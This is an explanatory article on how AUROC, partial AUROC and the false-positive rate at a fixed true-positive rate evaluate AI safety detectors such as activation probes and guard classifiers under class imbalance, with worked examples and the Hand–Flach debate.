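# AUROC and the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate in imbalanced safety classification

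## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A safety detector assigns a score to each prompt, model output or agent action, with higher scores for more suspicious cases. AI companies run such detectors on their models' traffic to catch, for example, requests for help with a cyberattack. Researchers often compare detectors using one of two metrics. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate is the share of harmless cases a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch a set share of the harmful ones, often 95%. A detector can do better than another on one metric and worse on the other. The practical meaning of both metrics also depends on how rare harm is, and on whether the harmless test cases are ordinary traffic or benign twins, which are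 harmless examples built to resemble particular harmful ones.

The detectors that researchers score this way include text classifiers, such as Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma, and language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to judge whether a case is harmful. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares those three text classifiers with a probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations.

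### From a score to a decision

A probe is a small formula that turns activations into one number, its score. A language-model judge produces text, so getting a score from it takes an extra step. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) gave the judge two possible continuations, one calling the case high-stakes and the other calling it low-stakes, and converted the likelihoods the model assigned to them into a probability. A score between 0 and 1 may not match the true probability of harm, so the share of harmful cases among those scored 0.80 may not be 80%. The calculations below need only the order of the scores.

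A detector turns scores into decisions by flagging every case whose score reaches a threshold and passing the rest. (Some papers require the score to exceed the threshold, which matters only when the two are equal.) A flag has different consequences in different systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for Google's Gemini models, where a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal answer. In the audit setting of *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), a flag sends the record of a finished agent session to a human analyst. A false alarm can deny a user the normal answer in the first case and takes up an analyst's time in the second, so the appropriate threshold may differ even if the scores are the same.

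Researchers can choose a threshold by fixing the false-positive rate, fixing the true-positive rate, or weighing both kinds of error. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts score above it, or 1% in a stricter setting. Abbasi and colleagues set it at the 20th percentile of the attack scores in their training data, which flags 80% of those attacks. Kramár and colleagues pick the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of both kinds of error on a validation set. They also test a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe alone decides cases with very low or very high scores and a language-model judge decides those in between.

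### The four outcomes

Suppose a detector scores a test set of fifteen cases. The five harmful ones score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.35. The ten harmless ones score 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The detector ranks four of the harmful cases above all the harmless ones, but the fifth falls among the harmless ones, as a well-disguised attack might.

At a fixed threshold, each case has one of four outcomes. A harmful case is a true positive (TP) if the detector flags it and a false negative (FN) if it does not. A harmless case is a false positive (FP) if the detector flags it and a true negative (TN) if it does not. "Positive" here means harmful or flagged as harmful.

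Four ratios of these counts matter for everything that follows:

- The true-positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. Other names for it are recall and sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. Some papers call it the false-block rate.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.
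- Prevalence, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN), is the share of all cases that are harmful. Many papers call it the base rate.

An FPR of 1% means the detector flags one in every hundred harmless cases. Readers can easily confuse this with the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus precision. That share can be far larger than 1% because its denominator is the number of alerts rather than the number of harmless cases.

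In the fifteen-case example the prevalence is 5/15, or one third, whatever the threshold. The other three ratios depend on where the threshold lies:

| Threshold | TP | FN | FP | TN | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the detector catches four of the five harmful cases with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches no more harmful cases and adds three false alarms, since only harmless cases score between those two values. At 0.35 the detector catches all five harmful cases but also flags four of the ten harmless ones. An operating point is a threshold together with the TPR and FPR it produces, so the table lists three operating points of one detector.

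### The ROC curve

Lowering the threshold can never reduce either rate, because every case the detector flagged before stays flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off across all thresholds, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The name comes from radar work during the Second World War, when engineers were trying to tell real objects from noise in a receiver's signal.

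Flach (2016), in *ROC Analysis*, gives a recipe for drawing the curve by hand. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest and start at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. Then go down the list, taking one step up for each harmful case and one step to the right for each harmless case. With five harmful and ten harmless cases, a step up is worth 1/5 and a step to the right is worth 1/10. The fifteen cases give this path:

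| Threshold lowered to | Newly flagged case | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | harmful | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.85 | harmful | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | harmful | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | harmless | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | harmless | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.50 | harmless | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | harmless | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.35 | harmful | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | harmless | 0.5 | 1.0 |
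| 0.20 | harmless | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 | harmless | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | harmless | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | harmless | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | harmless | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve rises along the left edge to a true-positive rate of 0.8, moves right for four steps, rises to 1, and then follows the top edge to the right corner, where the detector flags every case. If a harmful and a harmless case had the same score, no threshold could separate them, and the curve would have a single diagonal segment for the pair.

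A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. If a detector's scores are unrelated to harm, it flags about the same share of both classes at any threshold, so its curve stays close to the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A detector that returns only a yes or a no, like each of the judges that Kramár and colleagues prompt, has a single point instead of a curve.

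The curve does not show the thresholds. In the example, any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.80 gives the same point, with an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 0.8. Squaring all fifteen scores would leave the curve unchanged. An engineer who wants to run the detector at a given point on the curve has to use the scores to find a threshold that produces it.

### Two meanings of "imbalanced"

Papers on detection often call their problem imbalanced. This can mean either that the test set contains few harmful cases or that harmful cases are rare in real use, whatever the test set looks like.

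In safety work, the cases a classifier must catch are often rare in real use but common in its test set. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in test sets that contained both classes. None of the eleven varied that share. In real use, they expect successful hijacks to be a small share of an organisation's agent sessions, though nobody knows the exact figure. They found the evaluations through targeted searches and may have missed relevant work, but test sets elsewhere in the field show a similar pattern. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately sampled theirs so that half the cases were high-stakes. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tests whether language-model judges can spot hidden intentions in model outputs, also starts from an even split, although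 its authors think that most of the manipulation they study arises only at low rates in natural use.

The two kinds of imbalance cause different problems. Having few harmful test cases makes the TPR estimate coarse and uncertain. With five harmful cases, the estimate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so one unusual attack can lower it from 100% to 80%. Collecting more harmful cases fixes this. The rarity of harmful cases in real use lowers the share of the detector's alerts that are correct, and collecting more test data doesn't change that.

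Using a balanced test set does not in itself distort the TPR or the FPR, because the TPR is calculated only from harmful cases and the FPR only from harmless ones. If we copy each harmless case in the example a hundred times, there are 1,000 harmless cases and still five harmful ones, so the prevalence drops from 33% to about 0.5%. At the threshold of 0.45, the detector still catches four of the five harmful cases, and it now flags 300 of the 1,000 harmless ones, which is the same FPR of 0.3. Every point on the ROC curve stays the same. Precision falls from 4/7 to 4/304 because it is calculated from both classes.

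Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different skill on sets of 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50% of each set. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's ROC curve was the same at all three percentages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical deployment in which precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate while the AUROC does not change.

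Richardson and colleagues drew each class's scores from the same distribution at every class ratio, so their result only demonstrates how the arithmetic works. Abbasi and colleagues explicitly assume that a change in prevalence alone doesn't change the distribution of scores within each class. But real traffic can differ from a test set in more than the share of harmful prompts. If real users' harmless prompts look more suspicious than those in the test set, the FPR will rise whatever the prevalence.

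### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is the most familiar measure of a classifier and a poor one here. Flach writes it as a weighted average of the success rates in the two classes, with the prevalence π as the weight:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot(1-\text{FPR})$$

When π is small, accuracy depends almost entirely on the harmless cases. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 100 cases in 100,000 are harmful. A detector that flags nothing has a TPR and an FPR of 0, but its accuracy is 99.9% because it classifies all 99,900 harmless cases correctly.

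A useful detector can easily have lower accuracy than one that flags nothing. Suppose a detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful cases and has an FPR of 1%. It misses five harmful cases and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones, so it makes 1,004 errors and its accuracy is about 99.0%. Flagging nothing makes only 100 errors. A company that chose by accuracy would therefore switch off a detector that catches 95% of harmful cases. Few safety teams would agree with that choice, because accuracy counts a missed harmful case and a false alarm as equally bad.

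The formula gives a detector that flags nothing an accuracy of 1 − π. Another detector has higher accuracy only if π · TPR is larger than (1 − π) · FPR. This means its true positives must outnumber its false positives, or equivalently, its precision must be above one half. With a prevalence of 0.1% and a TPR of 95%, the FPR would have to be below about 0.095%, or fewer than one false alarm per thousand harmless cases.

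## What the area under the ROC curve measures

The ROC curve of the fifteen-case example has a height of 0.8 while the FPR goes from 0 to 0.4, and a height of 1 from there to the right edge. The area below it is 0.8 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.92, which is the detector's AUROC. This means that if someone draws one harmful and one harmless case at random from the test set, the harmful one has the higher score 92% of the time.

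### Why the area is a probability

The match follows from the steps of the curve. The curve takes one step up for each of the five harmful cases and one step to the right for each of the ten harmless cases, so the steps divide the unit square into a grid of five rows and ten columns. Each of the 50 cells corresponds to one harmful-harmless pair and has an area of 1/50.

The path takes scores from highest to lowest, so it steps right for the harmless case at 0.60 before it steps up for the harmful case at 0.35. It crosses the harmless case's column while still below the harmful case's row, so the cell where they meet lies above the curve. With the harmless case at 0.20, the path climbs past the row before it crosses the column, so the cell lies below the curve. In general, a cell lies below the curve exactly when its harmful case outscores its harmless case, so measuring the area amounts to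 counting the pairs that the detector puts in the right order.

In the example, the harmful cases at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 each score higher than all ten harmless ones, which makes 40 correctly ordered pairs. The harmful case at 0.35 scores higher than six harmless cases and lower than the four at 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. In total, 46 of the 50 pairs are correctly ordered, so the area under the curve is 0.92.

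For *m* harmful cases with scores $x_i$ and *n* harmless cases with scores $y_j$, the count becomes

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_i>y_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(x_i=y_j)\right]$$

where each **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The second term deals with ties.

The argument also works for smooth distributions of scores, as Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, shows with an integral. With harmful cases scoring higher, it reads

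$$\text{AUROC} = \int \text{TPR}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where *f* is the density of the harmless scores. Lowering the threshold slightly past *t* adds *f*(*t*)*dt* to the FPR, and so adds a strip of that width and of height TPR(*t*) to the area. TPR(*t*) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above *t*. Averaging it over the scores of random harmless cases gives the probability that a harmful case outscores a harmless one. The integral also makes AUROC the average TPR when all FPRs from 0 to 1 count equally.

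A detector whose scores are unrelated to harm has an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank harmful cases below harmless ones, so reversing its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Credit scoring and some other fields rescale AUROC so that chance is 0, which gives the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUROC − 1. In the example, it is 0.84.

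### Ties and the Mann–Whitney statistic

If the well-disguised attack had scored 0.40 instead of 0.35, it would have tied with one of the harmless cases. The ROC curve would then cross the cell for that pair diagonally. Half the cell would lie below the curve, which is why a tie counts as half a correct pair, and the area would be 46.5/50 = 0.93.

Ties hardly matter for a probe, which produces long decimals. They matter a great deal for a judge that returns only yes or no. Straight lines from its single operating point to the two corners of the square enclose an area of

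$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

If the detector in the example reported only whether each score was at least 0.45, its TPR would be 0.8, its FPR 0.3 and its AUROC 0.75, compared with 0.92 for the full scores. The difference comes from 19 pairs that are now tied, each of which counts as half a point regardless of how the full scores ordered it. Software would report 0.94 if it counted these ties as wins and 0.56 if it counted them as losses. Comparing the AUROC of a yes-or-no judge with that of a probe therefore partly measures how finely each one scores its cases.

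Statisticians used the pair count long before anyone applied it to detectors. The Mann–Whitney *U* statistic, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic, tests whether values in one group tend to be higher than values in another. *U* is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group is higher, with ties counting half, so AUROC is *U* divided by the total number of pairs, *mn*.

The link gives a quick way to compute AUROC, which starts by ranking all the cases from lowest score to highest and adding up the ranks of the harmful ones. In the example, those ranks are 7, 12, 13, 14 and 15, which sum to 61. Each rank is the number of cases at or below that score, including harmful ones, so the sum is too large by 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Subtracting 15 leaves 46, as before. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless cases, this method replaces 100 million comparisons with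 one sort of 101,000 scores.

### What AUROC does not depend on

AUROC describes a set of scores without reference to any particular threshold. A deployed detector needs a threshold, so an AUROC of 0.92 does not determine what share of attacks it will catch or what share of harmless prompts it will block.

AUROC, like the curve itself, depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every harmful case 0.51 and every harmless case 0.50 has a perfect AUROC of 1. Researchers can therefore use AUROC to compare a probe whose raw output can be any number with a judge that produces a probability. But a high AUROC is no evidence that the scores match the true probabilities of harm.

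Like the ROC curve, the area under it doesn't depend on prevalence. Copying each harmless case a hundred times turns 46 correctly ranked pairs out of 50 into 4,600 out of 5,000, so the area stays at 0.92. Other summaries of a ranking, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, do change with prevalence.

AUROC is also the same whether a missed attack is as bad as one false alarm or as bad as ten thousand. It does not reflect how harmful each request is, so ranking a request for nerve-agent synthesis below a harmless prompt lowers AUROC by the same amount as ranking a mild insult below that prompt.

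AUROC is useful when the threshold is still undecided. It lets researchers compare scores without guessing the threshold, and two researchers with the same scores get the same value. A team may have dozens of candidate probes, trained on different layers of a model, before anyone decides whether a flag will block an answer or send a session to an analyst. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, describe the same situation in medicine, where clinics serving different populations may need different thresholds for one screening test. They estimated that more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were using AUROC by the early 2010s.

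Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) note in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that measures like the area under the ROC curve are useful when someone must choose a method before the threshold is known. They warn that the resulting ranking of methods may not match practice once a user adopts a particular threshold, or if only a narrow range of thresholds matters.

### AUROC as a distance between two distributions

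We can use a simple model to judge how much better an AUROC of 0.99 is than one of 0.95. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the mean is μ for harmless scores and μ + *d*σ for harmful ones.

Draw a harmful score *X* and a harmless score *Y* independently. Their difference *X* − *Y* is also normal. Its mean is *d*σ, and because the variances of independent quantities add up, its variance is 2σ² and its standard deviation is √2 σ. The harmful case wins if the difference is above zero, and zero lies *d*σ/(√2 σ) = *d*/√2 standard deviations below the mean. Hence

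$$\text{AUROC} = P(X > Y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share of it that lies below a given value. Turning the formula round gives $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$.

| AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1 in 5 | 1.19 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 2.33 |
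| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 3.29 |

Raising AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95 takes an extra 1.14 standard deviations of separation. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes another 0.96, almost as much, although the increase in AUROC is only 0.04. Small differences in AUROC near the top of the scale can therefore reflect large differences between detectors.

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the formula holds whenever some order-preserving change of the scores would make both distributions normal with equal spread. Real scores may not meet even this condition. An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.99, but the fifteen scores look nothing like two overlapping normal distributions, since four attacks score far above every harmless case and one falls among the harmless scores, near the middle. If the spreads differ, with standard deviations σ₁ for harmful and σ₀ for harmless scores,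 the same derivation gives Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²)), and many combinations of means and spreads give the same AUROC.

### Hand's objection

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, argued in 2009 that it is incoherent to treat AUROC as a measure of how well a detector will classify, averaged over all thresholds, as many researchers do. Statisticians already knew that AUROC can mislead when two ROC curves cross, but he considered his objection more fundamental.

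His argument starts from costs. Let *c* be the cost of a missed harmful case as a fraction of the cost of a miss plus the cost of a false alarm, and let π be the prevalence. Up to a constant, the average loss at threshold *t* is

$$c\,\pi\,(1-\text{TPR}(t)) + (1-c)(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(t)$$

The threshold that minimizes this loss depends on *c*. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *c* is 0.9, and flagging every case whose probability of harm is above 10% minimizes the loss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

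Usually nobody knows *c* exactly, so it is natural to average the smallest achievable loss over all possible values of *c*, giving likelier values more weight. Hand showed that one choice of weights makes this average equal to 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC), so ranking detectors by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average loss. This choice weights each threshold in proportion to the number of cases that score there. But detectors spread their scores differently, so the implied weights on the cost ratios differ between detectors.

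Two made-up detectors show the effect. Both score 80 harmful and 80 harmless cases. Detector A has three score levels and detector B has two:

| Detector and score level | Harmful cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| A, high | 40 | 0 |
| A, middle | 40 | 40 |
| A, low | 0 | 40 |
| B, high | 70 | 10 |
| B, low | 10 | 70 |

Each detector gets 5,600 points from the 6,400 pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. Half of detector A's cases are at a level where the chance of harm is 50%. Hand's calculation therefore puts half of A's weight on the assumption that misses and false alarms are equally serious, and the rest on the two extremes at which one kind of error does not matter. Detector B has no cases at 50%. Half its weight goes to the assumption that a false alarm is seven times as serious as a miss, and half to the assumption that a miss is seven times as serious as a false alarm.

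How serious a miss is relative to a false alarm depends on what the attack can do and how much harm the false alarm causes, and neither changes when a team swaps one detector for another. Hand compared ranking detectors by AUROC to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the bare numbers. In his example, two curves with an AUROC of 0.75 imply very different beliefs about how serious the two errors are. The probability that they are equally serious is about 0.7 for one curve and zero for the other.

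The equal AUROCs of A and B also hide the fact that the better detector depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, B is better, because it makes 20 errors at its best threshold and A makes 40. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, A is better. It does best by flagging its high and middle levels, which catches every positive case with 40 false alarms, while B does best by flagging all 160 cases, which produces 80 false alarms.

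Hand proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every detector. Its default weighting over *c* is the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is symmetric and puts the most weight on equal costs and little on the extremes. Hand rescaled the loss so that 0 means no separation between the classes and 1 means perfect separation. On a small set of bank-customer data, he compared two logistic classifiers that used different information about the customers. The second had a higher AUROC than the first (0.591 against 0.567) but a lower H (0.035 against 0.038). The gaps are small and both classifiers are weak, so the example shows only that the two measures can rank classifiers differently. Unlike AUROC, H depends on prevalence. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later suggested an asymmetric default for unbalanced classes in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*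 (2012).

### The reply and what survives

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) begin their reply to Hand, *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by separating two uses of AUROC. The first is as the probability that a random positive outranks a random negative. This meaning is the same for every classifier, and Hand's argument does not affect it. The dispute is only about the second use, as an average of classification performance.

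On that question they reject one of Hand's assumptions, that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Many users know nothing about ROC curves, and a threshold that is best on validation data may not be best on new data. Flach and colleagues instead imagine a user who draws a case at random and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are. They treat all balances between the two kinds of error as equally likely, folding prevalence into that balance. The expected loss is then

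$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}$$

This set-up is the same for every classifier, so the average is coherent and a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. They also criticise the H measure, whose Beta(2,2) weights they find no less arbitrary than uniform ones. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) extended the approach to other metrics, where different ways of choosing a threshold lead to different familiar measures.

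The formula also shows that the imagined user chooses thresholds in a strange way. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because the user takes the threshold from a random case, which is often a bad choice although a faultless threshold exists.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos pointed out in 2013 that taking the threshold from a random case makes every share of flagged cases, from almost none to almost all, equally likely. They accept that AUROC is coherent for screening problems in which a limited budget fixes the share of cases to investigate and nobody knows that share yet, but they doubt that anyone facing such a problem would consider flagging 2% and 98% equally plausible. They also restated the original objection without using misclassification costs. If a user flags every case whose probability of harm exceeds some value, AUROC is still equivalent to an average of accuracy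 over such values, and the weights in that average still differ between classifiers.

Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing two classifiers. Hand fixes beliefs about misclassification costs, while Flach and colleagues fix a rule for drawing thresholds. That rule is hard to defend for safety detectors, because half the thresholds it draws flag at least half of all traffic, and a team that can review one session in a hundred would not use them. The objection therefore holds against using AUROC to forecast the misclassification cost of a detector, but it doesn't cast doubt on a claim that one probe orders 97% of harmful-harmless pairs correctly and another 92%.

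### Keeping only part of the curve

If most of the curve describes thresholds that nobody would use, one remedy is to measure only the rest. Partial AUROC is the area under a chosen stretch of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of 0 up to some limit *p*. Dividing by *p* turns it into the average TPR over that stretch:

$$\text{partial AUROC}(p) = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^{p} \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR})$$

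The partial AUROC is also the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the right order, but it counts only the highest-scoring share *p* of harmless cases. In the fifteen-case example, setting *p* to 0.4 keeps the harmless cases at 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. These form 20 pairs with the harmful cases, of which 16 are in the right order, so the partial AUROC is 0.80, compared with a full AUROC of 0.92. It is lower because it excludes easy comparisons with low-scoring harmless cases, such as those at 0.10 and 0.02.

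Papers differ on whether they divide by *p*. Without the division, the example gives 0.32. The chance level also differs from the full AUROC's 0.5. With the division, a detector with random scores gets *p*/2, its average TPR over the stretch, which is 0.05 for a limit of 0.1. A partial AUROC is hard to interpret unless the paper gives both the limit and the scaling.

Which detector has the higher partial AUROC can also depend on the limit. Detectors A and B have the same full AUROC. With a limit of 0.05, the partial AUROC is about 0.53 for A and 0.18 for B, because A's high level contains half the attacks and no harmless cases. With a limit of 0.25, it is about 0.63 for A and 0.66 for B. A researcher who sets the limit after seeing the curves can therefore choose which detector scores higher. Hand and Anagnostopoulos add that whether a partial area is coherent in Hand's sense depends on how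 the researcher sets the interval and how users choose thresholds within it.

A limit on the FPR alone does not exclude thresholds that miss most attacks. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, therefore set both a maximum FPR and a minimum TPR, and count only the area under the curve that lies within both limits. They had medical tests in mind, where false positives use up scarce treatment and missed cases of a lethal disease are unacceptable. Researchers had previously handled the TPR requirement by starting the area at the FPR where each curve first reaches the minimum TPR. That area still includes the region below the minimum TPR, and Yang and colleagues draw two curves whose ranking reverses when that region is counted.

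In the fifteen-case example, requiring a TPR of at least 0.8 and an FPR of at most 0.5 leaves five pairs, which match the hardest attack, scored 0.35, with each of the five most suspicious harmless cases. The detector orders only one of these pairs correctly, the one with the harmless case scored 0.30. It therefore orders 20% of these pairs correctly, compared with 92% of all pairs. With so few pairs, changing a single score could change the 20% figure a lot, and narrower limits make this problem worse.

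Limits can also apply to the TPR alone, for example by keeping only the part of the curve where the TPR is above 90%. Narrowing that range to a single TPR leaves one point on the curve, and only the FPR at that point is left to report.

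## What the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate measures

Computing the FPR at a fixed TPR, such as 95%, takes three steps:

1. Sort the *m* harmful scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply *m* by the required TPR, round up to a whole number *k*, and take the *k*-th harmful score as the threshold.
3. Count the harmless scores at or above that threshold and divide by *n*, the number of harmless cases.

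With $x_{(k)}$ for the *k*-th highest harmful score, $y_j$ for the harmless scores and *q* for the required TPR, this is

$$\text{FPR at TPR } q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(y_j \ge x_{(k)}\right), \qquad k = \lceil qm \rceil$$

In the fifteen-case example, the harmful scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.35. A TPR of 80% requires flagging four of the five, so the threshold is 0.80 and the FPR is 0. A TPR of 100% requires flagging all five, which lowers the threshold to 0.35 and raises the FPR to 0.40. A TPR of 95% also requires all five, because 95% of five is 4.75, so the FPR is again 0.40. On any test set with fewer than 20 harmful cases, a 95% TPR allows no misses.

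Every threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.80 catches exactly four harmful cases, but the FPR falls from 0.40 to 0 as the threshold rises through that range. Step 2 uses the harmful score itself, 0.80, as the threshold, which gives the lowest FPR in the range. Code that takes the last point on the ROC curve with a TPR of 0.8 would report an FPR of 0.40 for the same detector.

### The hardest attacks set the threshold

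In the example, the disguised attack's score of 0.35 sets the threshold at 95% TPR. The other four harmful cases could have any scores of 0.35 or higher and the FPR would still be 0.40. If the disguised attack had scored 0.55, only two harmless cases would be at or above the threshold and the FPR would be 0.20. If it had scored 0.01, the detector would have to flag every harmless case to catch it, and the FPR would be 1.

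On a larger test set, the threshold is roughly the 5th percentile of the harmful scores. The metric is therefore the fraction of harmless cases that score at least as high as an attack near the bottom of the harmful ranking. The attacks below the threshold are the misses that a 95% TPR allows, and their exact scores do not affect the metric.

This makes the result sensitive to the mix of attacks in the test set. Suppose someone adds 95 crude attacks to the example, all scoring above 0.95. There are now 100 harmful cases, and the detector can reach 95% TPR by catching only the crude ones. The FPR at 95% TPR falls from 0.40 to 0, although the same detector still cannot tell the disguised attack from ordinary traffic. A separate FPR for each type of attack would show the problem.

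### Where the 95% comes from

Research on out-of-distribution detection often uses the 95% level. This research aims to detect when an image classifier receives a picture unlike those it was trained to recognise. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) used the FPR at 95% TPR as one of its metrics. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) listed it among the established metrics for the task, and *In or Out?* (2023) describes 95% as the most commonly used level in the field.

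Nothing in the calculation favours 95% over 90% or 99%, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In the model with two normal distributions of equal spread, the threshold that catches a share *q* of harmful cases lies $d - \Phi^{-1}(q)$ standard deviations above the harmless mean. The share of harmless cases above it is

$$\text{FPR at TPR } q = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) - d\right)$$

| Required TPR | FPR if *d* = 2.33 | FPR if *d* = 3.29 |
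|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 14.8% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 24.8% | 5.0% |
| 99% | 50.0% | 16.8% |

These separations correspond to AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.99. Raising the required TPR from 80% to 95% multiplies the FPR by about 3.6 in the first column and about 7 in the second. An FPR at 80% TPR from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an FPR at 95% TPR from another.

The papers on out-of-distribution detection treat familiar images as the positive class, which can confuse readers who come from safety work. A TPR of 95% then means that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images, and the FPR is the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines the metric this way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the same definition but links the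 metric to false alarms. If the detector is meant to raise an alarm about unfamiliar images, the ones it accepts are misses.

For a safety detector, this labelling would make harmless prompts the positive class. The "FPR at 95% TPR" would then be the share of attacks that get through when the detector passes 95% of harmless prompts. With harmful as the positive class, that share is one minus the TPR at 5% FPR. In the fifteen-case example, passing at least 95% of the ten harmless cases means passing all ten, so the threshold must be above 0.70. The detector then misses one of the five attacks, which makes the reversed metric 0.20. The FPR at 95% TPR with harmful as the positive class is 0.40.

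A reader can't tell from AUROC which class a paper labelled positive, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every correctly ordered pair correctly ordered. The area under the precision-recall curve does change, and both the 2017 and the 2018 paper report it twice, once with each class as positive. When a paper treats attacks as out-of-distribution inputs, a reader needs to know which class is positive before comparing its FPR at 95% TPR with other results.

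### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

The TPR at 1% FPR comes from the same calculation with the classes swapped. The researcher sorts the harmless scores, finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them, and calculates the fraction of harmful cases it flags. The example has only ten harmless cases, so a 1% limit allows no false positives. The threshold therefore lies just above 0.70, and the TPR is 0.8.

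The TPR at 1% FPR depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases. If the harmless case at 0.70 had scored 0.99, the TPR at 1% FPR would fall from 0.8 to 0, because every attack scores below 0.99. The FPR at 95% TPR would stay at 0.40. Moving the disguised attack from 0.35 to 0.01 would instead raise the FPR at 95% TPR from 0.40 to 1 and leave the TPR at 1% FPR at 0.8.

Fixing the TPR makes sense when a team must catch a certain share of attacks. If a company must block 95% of requests for help with nerve agents, the FPR at 95% TPR is the share of harmless prompts it will also block. The company can then decide whether its users will put up with that or whether it needs a better detector.

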